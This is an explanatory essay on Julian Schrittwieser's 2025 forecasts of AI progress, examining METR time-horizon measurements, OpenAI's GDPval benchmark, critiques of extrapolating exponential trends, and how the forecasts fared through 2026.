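# Julian Schrittwieser's "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" and its AI forecasts for 2026 and 2027

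## What did Schrittwieser predict, and on what evidence?

"Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" is a short blog post about the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Julian Schrittwieser published it on his personal website on 27 September 2025, while commentators were debating whether AI was a bubble and whether the models had stopped improving. He extended the trends in two published measurements of what AI models can do and made three forecasts, due by mid-2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

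Schrittwieser worked at DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. He then moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is forecasting the progress of a product his employer sells.

### The argument of the post

The "Again" in the title refers to Covid-19. An exponential quantity doubles at a regular interval, so it looks negligible for a long time and then becomes very large within a few doublings. Schrittwieser recalls that in the early weeks of the pandemic, anyone who extended the curve of infections could see what was coming, but politicians, journalists and most public commentators kept treating it as a remote or local problem. He thinks people are now making the same mistake about AI.

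Schrittwieser criticizes two ways people judge AI progress. Some see a model make mistakes when writing a program or designing a website and conclude that AI will never do such work at a human level, even though a few years earlier it would have been science fiction for a model to attempt it at all. Others chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and conclude that progress has stalled. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, a model released two months after another will handle tasks about 22% longer. Few people would notice that difference in conversation, but at the same rate task length more than triples in a year.

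Schrittwieser instead looks at measurements that span years, starting with one from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. They found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the version of the study that Schrittwieser cites, from March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. By late September that model was seven months old, so one doubling was due. He checked METR's running chart, which by then included xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and found the best of them above two hours, slightly ahead of the trend. This is a fair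 test because the original fit hadn't used the newer data, but it's a limited one because it covers only one doubling.

Then he raises an objection himself: all this is software, which is the work that engineers at AI companies know best and are most likely to have tuned their models for. His reply is GDPval, a test that OpenAI had published two days before his post, in which professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with human work. He sees a similar trend there, with GPT-5 close to the human experts. A reader might think the GDPval curve is levelling off at GPT-5. Schrittwieser puts that down to GPT-5 being a consumer-focused product, and points out that Claude Opus 4.1, which came out slightly earlier, did considerably better. (He also commends OpenAI for publishing a test on which a competitor's model won. The competitor was his own employer.)

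After so many years of steady improvement, he writes, a sudden stop would be extremely surprising, and even a "relatively conservative" extrapolation gives the following:

1. Models will be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026.
2. At least one model will "match the performance of human experts across many industries" before the end of 2026.
3. By the end of 2027, models will "frequently outperform experts on many tasks".

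Only the full-day forecast has a number in it, and even there he doesn't name a success rate. "Many industries", "frequently" and "many tasks" are all up for interpretation. He ends by defending the method: drawing straight lines on graphs, he thinks, will give you a better picture of the future than most experts will. (The lines are straight because the vertical axis is logarithmic, so that each doubling takes up the same height.)

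### How METR gets from timed experts to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that holds its running chart, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. An agent here is a model with tools, running in a loop so that it can carry out many steps by itself. The probability is usually 50%, and "time horizon" without a percentage refers to the 50% horizon.

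Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks and rated each by how long it takes a person. Sixty-six are single steps that take between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. These were included because models from before 2023 fail at nearly everything longer. Another 97 are software tasks that take between one minute and thirty hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research-engineering problems that take eight hours each. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 sessions totalling 2,529 hours. A task's time rating is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable attempts.

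Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt is scored automatically as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly the score the humans achieved.

Then comes the curve. For each agent the researchers fit

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

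where *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers that the fit chooses separately for each agent. When a task takes exactly *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. So *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer.

With natural logarithms, the same formula means that the odds of success equal (*h*/*t*) raised to the power *β*. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so if *β* is 1, the task has to be a quarter of *h*. Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a *β* between roughly 0.8 and 1. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If its *β* is 1, its odds on an eight-hour task are 137 to 480, or a 22% chance. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore gets some longer tasks right and some shorter ones wrong.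 METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this to be roughly true except for tasks that take humans between about two and thirty minutes.

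Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fit a line. GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes, between eleven and twelve doublings later. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's time horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy or hard for AI raises or lowers every model's horizon together. The doubling time for models from 2024 onward was 143 days, and they thought the pace might have picked up. METR repeated in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that recent progress may have been faster than the long-term trend.

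A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. The most common mistake is to read it as how long an AI can keep running. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. A model could also spend a week on something a person would finish in a morning, without raising its time horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row don't count as a thousand-hour task either, since a thousand people could each do one. Schrittwieser's phrase about working autonomously "for full days" is best read as a time horizon of eight hours, given the trend it comes from, although it sounds like a claim about running time.

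The eight hours refer to the time a task takes contractors who are new to the work, as a new hire or freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, a contractor's eight-hour task would take someone who knows the project about half an hour to an hour and a half. The agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, those with features like a changing environment or limited resources, although their scores there were improving at a similar rate.

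### How GDPval compares models with professionals

GDPval covers many more kinds of work than METR's tasks do. In GDPval, a professional compares two pieces of work and says which is better, whereas METR fits a curve to task length.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and real estate agents. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and have the largest total wage bills among occupations in those sectors whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made in response, such as a legal brief, spreadsheet or care plan. The average task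 takes an expert about seven hours.

Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and the competing products, without labels, and rank the products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the AI's work to be at least as good as the human's.

At this price, OpenAI didn't grade everything. The 1,320 tasks that Schrittwieser mentions are the full set, but the published results come from a "gold subset" of 220, five per occupation. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, the best of the seven models tested. GPT-5 had 39.0%. (Patwardhan and colleagues label the GPT-5 figure simply a "win rate", but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* lists GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins and ties together, beside 70.9% for the newer model, so the figure evidently includes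 ties.)

The comparison was meant to be blind, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that style could reveal which model had written a response. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders were also inconsistent, as two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

Schrittwieser attributes Claude's lead over GPT-5 to OpenAI having built GPT-5 for consumers. The paper is more specific, reporting that Claude did best on looks (document formatting, slide layout) and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The figures by file format in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) fit this. Claude won just 14% of the time on plain text, against 22% for GPT-5, but 45% to 48% of the time on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The text tasks come from different occupations than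 the slide tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, some of the lead that Schrittwieser took as evidence that the trend was intact looks like better formatting. Formatting is part of professional work, and the graders were right to count it, but improving it is narrower progress than "almost matching experts" suggests.

The tasks are also tidier than a real job. Each request contains the full context, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask the client questions or revise. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, as METR's curves would suggest. A second set of experts reviewed GPT-5's losses and most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including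 roughly 3% that were "catastrophic".

Schrittwieser presents his forecasts as signs that 2026 would be "pivotal" for bringing AI into the wider economy, so it matters what a given win rate is worth to an employer. Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for someone who tries the model once, checks the result, and redoes the job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)\,H$$

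where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the win rate and *H* the time the expert would need alone. The expert needs 404 minutes on average and the review takes 109. GPT-5 itself needs under five minutes, so on raw speed it is 90 times faster than the expert. But put in its 39% win rate and the total comes to about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. Nearly all of the advantage goes on checking and redoing. A higher *w* helps a lot here, and a faster model barely helps at all.

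One thing about GDPval sits awkwardly with the title of the post, which is that the trend isn't exponential. In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company calls it "a clear linear trend", and the paper says much the same. OpenAI's models went from 12.5% for GPT-4o in spring 2024 to 39.0% for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 1.8 percentage points a month. (A percentage can't keep doubling for long anyway.)

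Linear growth would be enough for a model to match experts by the end of 2026, as Schrittwieser forecast. At 1.8 points a month, GPT-5's score would reach 50% around February 2026, and Claude's would get there before the end of 2025. Counting 50% as a match is slightly generous, because the score counts every tie in the AI's favour, but the forecast left most of a year to spare. The forecast for the end of 2027 is a weak claim if read loosely, because a model that already equals or beats the expert in 47.6% of comparisons is arguably not far from outperforming experts "frequently" on "many tasks". It adds much to the 2026 forecast only if it means that models will win clearly and in most fields.

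### The arithmetic behind "mid-2026"

The full-day forecast is the only one that depends on an exponential. GPT-5 came out in early August 2025 with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Eight hours is 480 minutes, which is 3.5 times as long. Since log₂ 3.5 is about 1.8, an eight-hour time horizon was about 1.8 doublings away, and the date for reaching it depends on how long a doubling takes.

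| Doubling time | Basis | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Faster recent pace | Mid-March 2026 |
| 143 days (4.7 months) | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2024 onward | Late April 2026 |
| About 6 months | What the forecast requires | End of June 2026 |
| 207 days (6.8 months) | Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
| 7 months | The rounded figure that Schrittwieser cites | Late August 2026 |

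On the seven-month trend that the post cites, the forecast is about two months too early. It needed progress slightly faster than the long-run average, so "conservative" is an odd description of it. The gap is small, though. The confidence interval for the long-run doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives dates from early June to mid-October 2026, which includes the end of June. METR (2026) later recalculated the doubling time as 196 days, which would give late July, slightly closer to his forecast.

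The date also depends on the starting point. The calculation starts from GPT-5's score, which was slightly above the trend line, so it assumes that the best models would stay that far above it. It also assumes that the 137-minute estimate is accurate. If GPT-5's true time horizon had been 90 minutes, the seven-month trend would reach eight hours about four months later, around the end of 2026. These dates are for a 50% chance of success. Someone who takes "autonomously work for full days" to mean dependable work would want at least the 80% time horizon, which is four to six times shorter and would reach eight hours between late 2027 and early 2028 on the same trend.

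Schrittwieser's word "conservative" makes more sense given what he said a month later. In an October 2025 interview with Matt Turck, an investor and AI podcast host, he said that people inside the leading AI companies saw no slowdown, and that the length of tasks models could do entirely on their own was doubling every three or four months. Starting from GPT-5, that pace leads to an eight-hour time horizon between late January and mid-March 2026. If he had that rate in mind in September, "mid-2026" included a margin of at least three months. Under the published trend, with a doubling time of seven months, the forecast had no margin, so it was cautious only if the speed-up since 2024 was real and would last.

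## Is it sound to extend these trends?

Most direct replies to Schrittwieser's post came from online commenters, whose main complaint was about Covid. The more detailed criticism concerns METR's chart. Some of it predates the post, and much of it came in 2026 from people who thought investors and AI safety researchers were relying too heavily on one graph. It also applies to the post, because the full-day forecast extends METR's trend line by nine months.

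### Covid infections levelled off too

The commenters pointed out that Covid is no longer growing exponentially. An epidemic slows when it starts to run out of people to infect, or when people start avoiding each other, and the curve of total infections bends into an S-shape (a sigmoid, or logistic curve). One commenter brought up airliners, whose speeds someone in the 1970s might have expected to keep rising. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so you can't tell from a good fit so far which of the two a trend is following.

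Whether it is sound to extend these trends depends on how far ahead you look. Nobody in the argument thinks AI progress can stay exponential forever. A person who extended the infection curve in early March 2020 would have been about right for the next few weeks and far too high a year later, and Schrittwieser's comparison is with those few weeks. METR's trend had already gone through between eleven and twelve doublings, and the full-day forecast needed about 1.8 more. A good case against that forecast would need a reason for growth to slow in that period. Some commenters argued that it would, because developers had already trained their models on nearly all the useful text on the internet. Others answered that people had worried about this a year earlier, and that progress had continued with synthetic data and practice on coding and maths problems.

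A rule of thumb puts a number on the short-term case. Suppose nobody knows what limits a trend, and today is equally likely to be any point in its life. Then the chance that a trend that has lasted *T* years will last at least another *t* is

$$P = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

METR's trend was about 6.6 years old in September 2025, which gives it about a 90% chance of lasting until mid-2026 and about a 75% chance of lasting until the end of 2027. These figures are probably a bit high, because people tend to notice a trend once it's impressive, so they're more likely to be looking at the later part. Still, the Covid comparison supports the 2026 forecasts better than the 2027 one.

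### The paper that put the turning point in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the fullest case for an S-curve. It fits one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and places the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had tried a logistic curve in its original study but dismissed it because the inflection point was far in the future.

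The two results probably differ because the fits measure error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm. In minutes, GPT-2's two-second horizon is negligible beside a half-hour miss on GPT-5, so Ge and colleagues' fit depends mostly on a handful of recent models. On a logarithmic scale every doubling counts equally, so METR's fit draws on all six years of doublings. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different error measures make the comparison unfair, and say they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to prove one.

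Their simple sigmoid was already in trouble when they published it. A sigmoid is at half its final height at the inflection point. The best models in June 2025 had time horizons of around two hours, so this one flattens out at around four. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and isn't in their data, had about five. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 literally, but even the bottom of the interval is above the sigmoid's ceiling. (ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and the abstract still puts the inflection point in the past.)

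The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats AI progress as two technologies that multiply each other. One is the base model. The other is "reasoning", the training that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024, which gets a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The time horizon of a model released on date *d* is then

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

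where *b* and *r* are separate sigmoids for the base model and for reasoning, and the two *γ*s set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each component passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. A run of breakthroughs can therefore look like one exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

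But this model and METR's trend give similar projections until about 3 July 2026. Someone who fully accepted the model would have had no extra reason to doubt the full-day forecast, and would have disagreed with Schrittwieser only about what came after it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, just before the two projections diverge. In METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that those capabilities have become harder to measure. The rapid improvement they report doesn't sound like a plateau, although their warning suggests that one would be hard to spot.

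In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they fitted the past equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. He seems right that the existing points can't settle which curve is correct. The new points that arrived in early 2026 favoured the exponential over an early plateau.

### Why should time horizons double at all?

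Nobody has a theory of why these trends should continue. Schrittwieser extends them because they have been consistent for years, and his post doesn't explain what keeps them going.

METR's trend relates AI performance to the date, which has no effect on a model by itself, so the trend continues only while companies keep increasing whatever causes the improvement. A defender of extending it can point to scaling laws, which researchers also found by measurement and which AI companies have relied on in making very large investments. But those laws relate a model's accuracy at predicting text to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it, all of which a company can pay to increase.

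Slower growth in computing power is the most obvious thing that could slow these trends. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, cites an estimate that computing power and time horizons have both historically grown by three to four times a year. (A seven-month doubling time works out at 3.3 times a year.) The post argues that companies can't keep increasing computing power this fast much beyond 2030, when doing so would cost trillions of dollars. Schrittwieser's last forecast is for 2027, well before then.

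The recent speed-up looks less dependable. According to the same post, the doubling time since 2024 has been about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and the suspected cause is a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. AI companies used to devote little of their computing power to it, so they could expand it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. If this argument is right, the seven-month doubling time should return in 2026 or 2027.

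Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning did less than this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. Companies did scale up reinforcement learning a great deal, but when GPT-5 came out, its time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress did speed up, but without very large jumps.

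The full-day forecast hardly depends on who is right. Suppose the slowdown had begun when Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, with a time horizon of about five hours. The gains from any one-off boost would have remained, so eight hours would have been only 0.68 doublings away. Even at the seven-month pace, that takes less than five months, which puts the date in mid-April 2026. A slowdown is a greater threat to the 2027 forecast, which relies on two more years of growth from sources that nobody has identified with confidence.

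### Few long tasks and rough human times

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, is about METR's tasks. In 2025 the best models had time horizons of between one and four hours, and METR's original task suite had just 14 tasks of that length. Their descriptions were public, and most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems. A company that wanted a higher score could train its model on similar problems. It might also do this without thinking about METR, because its customers want those skills.

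With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can change the result substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its time horizon was 59 minutes because it failed the six tasks of two to four hours.

METR has since enlarged the task suite and checked whether companies might have trained their models on its public tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) recalculates the time horizons without those tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. If companies had trained on them, their models' time horizons should have fallen. Most moved by only 5 to 10%, some upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, which dropped 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks,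 and METR suspects that the model is just good at that type of problem.

That may well be true, but the check can only detect training on the public tasks themselves. A model trained on thousands of similar problems would do better on the private ones too. This wouldn't be a problem if the skill carried over to ordinary work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it doesn't carry over well, because the task lengths OpenAI and Google measure in their own work are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

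The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. When task lengths are measured with error, the longest ones are usually overestimates, so this probably inflates the time horizons of the best models. One correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

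In *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin criticizes the human timings and the realism of the tasks. METR itself found that contractors were far slower than the people who maintained the code, which supports his criticism. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, had already objected in 2025 that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard the task is for an AI.

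Nguyen and Fithian tested something close to Marcus's complaint. They replaced METR's straight line relating task difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve, and refitted the model on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

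The leading models crossed that easy stretch after GPT-4, whose time horizon was about four minutes. If the trend had depended on that stretch, growth should have slowed afterward, but by Greenblatt's figures it sped up. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, but they warn that the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours and that there's no particular reason for longer tasks to follow the same trend.

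In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's own correction lowered them. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

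Predicting when a trend will reach a given point requires knowing its current level as well as its growth rate. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is 1.2 doublings, or more than eight months at a doubling time of seven months. Schrittwieser's "mid-2026" could therefore be eight months too early or too late even if his doubling time is exactly right.

### Exponential in what?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects to the word "exponential". Measuring how fast something grows requires a scale with equal units, like temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount hotter. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. METR's time horizons curve upwards, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises in roughly a straight line. He thinks both show essentially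 the same trend with the vertical axis stretched differently. If hours of human time measured capability in equal units, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (about five hours to about twelve) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI an ability score based on which tasks it solved, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). So it's about as fair to describe METR's data as ability rising at a steady rate, which becomes exponential growth when converted into hours.

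*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical forum essay, argues that time horizons are an odd measure for people too, since nobody would use them to explain Isaac Newton's or James Watt's productivity. None of this weakens the full-day forecast much, because Schrittwieser predicted a number of hours, and employers pay for hours of work whether or not they measure intelligence. The objection weakens the post's title more, along with any general claim that AI is improving exponentially.

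GDPval has a more basic problem as evidence of exponential growth. Its win-or-tie rate can't exceed 100%, so Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% could double only once more. Ge and colleagues explain that METR introduced the time horizon partly because bounded scores can't show whether growth is exponential. A score's growth also has to slow as it approaches 100%, even if models keep improving just as fast, so a flat GDPval curve in 2027 wouldn't prove that progress had stopped.

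Converting the rate to odds removes the ceiling. GPT-4o's 12.5% is odds of 1 to 7, and GPT-5's 39.0% is about 1 to 1.6. That is 2.2 doublings in 15 months, or about one every seven months, which seems close to METR's trend. The match shouldn't persuade anyone, because it rests on two models and, as Lewis points out, doubling the odds of winning a comparison doesn't make a model twice as good at the job. However, Schrittwieser's forecast about matching experts doesn't depend on exponential growth.

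### Fields other than software

METR looked for the same trend elsewhere in July 2025, in a study by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng that covered nine benchmarks. The median doubling time was close to four months, shorter than the seven months Schrittwieser cites, but the range ran from 2.5 months to 17. The length of task that AI can handle therefore grows 28-fold in a year at the fastest rate and about 60% at the slowest. The study is decent evidence that time horizons are growing outside METR's own tasks, but such varied rates are a poor basis for predicting a single date for many industries.

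Witkin doesn't accept even the first part. In a comment at Transformer, an AI newsletter, he replied that the other benchmarks share METR's faults. He says that annotators guessed many of the human times, that the tasks are no more realistic, and that the leading companies tune their models for all of them. If he's right, the agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same errors could produce it. But shared errors would more easily explain why every curve rises than why one doubles seven times as fast as another. That difference may arise because companies tuned harder for some tests than for others.

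In some fields the time horizon may not be a useful measure. Kwa and Cheng found only a weak relationship between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them, and questioned whether the metric was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that the time people need was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An eight-hour time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a task that takes a lawyer or a nurse seven hours, and the forecast about "many industries" has to rest on direct comparisons with people in those jobs.

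## Could AI do a full day's work by mid-2026?

By METR's measure, AI could do a full day's work about four months before Schrittwieser's mid-2026 date. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. But a model with an eight-hour time horizon still fails about half the time on an eight-hour task, and Schrittwieser never gave a success rate. If "autonomously work for full days" means succeeding 80% of the time, no measurement showed a model doing it by the end of June. If it means completing the work an employee does in a day, data from inside OpenAI suggests that models still couldn't in November.

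### An even chance on an eight-hour task

METR's estimates for the leading models rose as follows:

| Model | Date METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | No reliable figure |
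| GPT-6 Astra | 20 November 2026 | About a working week |

Opus 4.5 was the leading model in January, when AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used its time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as an example. Rein co-authored METR's original study. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was then double that for GPT-5.2, which was only two months older.

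METR revised its estimate for Opus 4.6 to 12 hours on 3 March, after correcting a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. When Joel Becker of METR talked to Lee, he remembered the estimate as 14.5 hours, which is probably the figure from before the correction. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20.

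The estimate is this fragile because the hardest tasks in the suite take people only about 30 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 was solving several of the hardest. In January, METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but within weeks this was too few.

The bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is below eight, so the February estimate alone doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Very roughly, it leaves a one-in-six chance that the true figure was under eight hours. Results on individual tasks are more direct evidence, because they don't depend on where a fitted curve crosses 50%. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. In May,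 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had not published time horizons for some other models from that spring, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its chart may understate what was available by June.

The forecast therefore came true on the reading closest to the trend Schrittwieser was extending, and it came true early because the recent speed-up continued. Lee gives GPT-5 about three hours, above METR's original estimate, and going from three hours to twelve is two doublings in six months. That fits the three or four months per doubling that Schrittwieser described to Matt Turck much better than the seven months in his post.

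The result also depends on using METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and gets a time horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.4 hours for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. By that measure, the forecast had come true five months before Schrittwieser made it. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so "a full day" doesn't mean much without specifying the kind of work.

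### Four times out of five

When Schrittwieser wrote his post, the best 80% time horizon was GPT-5's, at 25 minutes. The previous record was 20 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80% time horizon, within the usual range of four to six times. At ratios in that range, a model needs a 50% time horizon of 32 to 48 hours to have an 80% time horizon of eight hours.

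Opus 4.6 was nowhere near that, reliably solving only four of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. An employer who gave it a day-long programming job in February had a decent chance of getting a working result, but would have needed a way to check it.

METR couldn't have confirmed a 50% time horizon of 32 hours in June even if a model had one. Its update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

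The times for these new, longer tasks are less precise because they are more likely to be estimates than timed attempts. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs.

The new results allow a rough check on the earlier ones. Counting back from a 40-hour working week at 3.6 months per doubling puts the 50% time horizon past eight hours by early March 2026, close to when Opus 4.6 came out, and at about 16 hours at the end of June. This calculation starts from the date of METR's update, but GPT-6 Astra was released some time before that, so the June figure should be somewhat higher. It would have to be twice as high to bring the 80% time horizon up to eight hours, so the stricter reading of the forecast almost certainly failed in mid-2026. That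 reading may have been about right by November, since 40 hours is in the middle of the range from 32 to 48.

### A day at someone's job

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. First, the eight hours are how long the work would take a contractor new to the project, not an employee who knows it. Second, nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Third, most jobs involve other people and don't consist of well-specified problems that can be scored automatically. When METR's researchers graded AI work as a whole, instead of relying on automatic tests, the agents did substantially worse.

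Lee adds that an employee often has to work out what the task is, and that the goal may change halfway through. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the finished work is good. He expects these complications to matter more as tasks get longer, because a one-hour task usually starts with a settled goal, unlike most one-month tasks.

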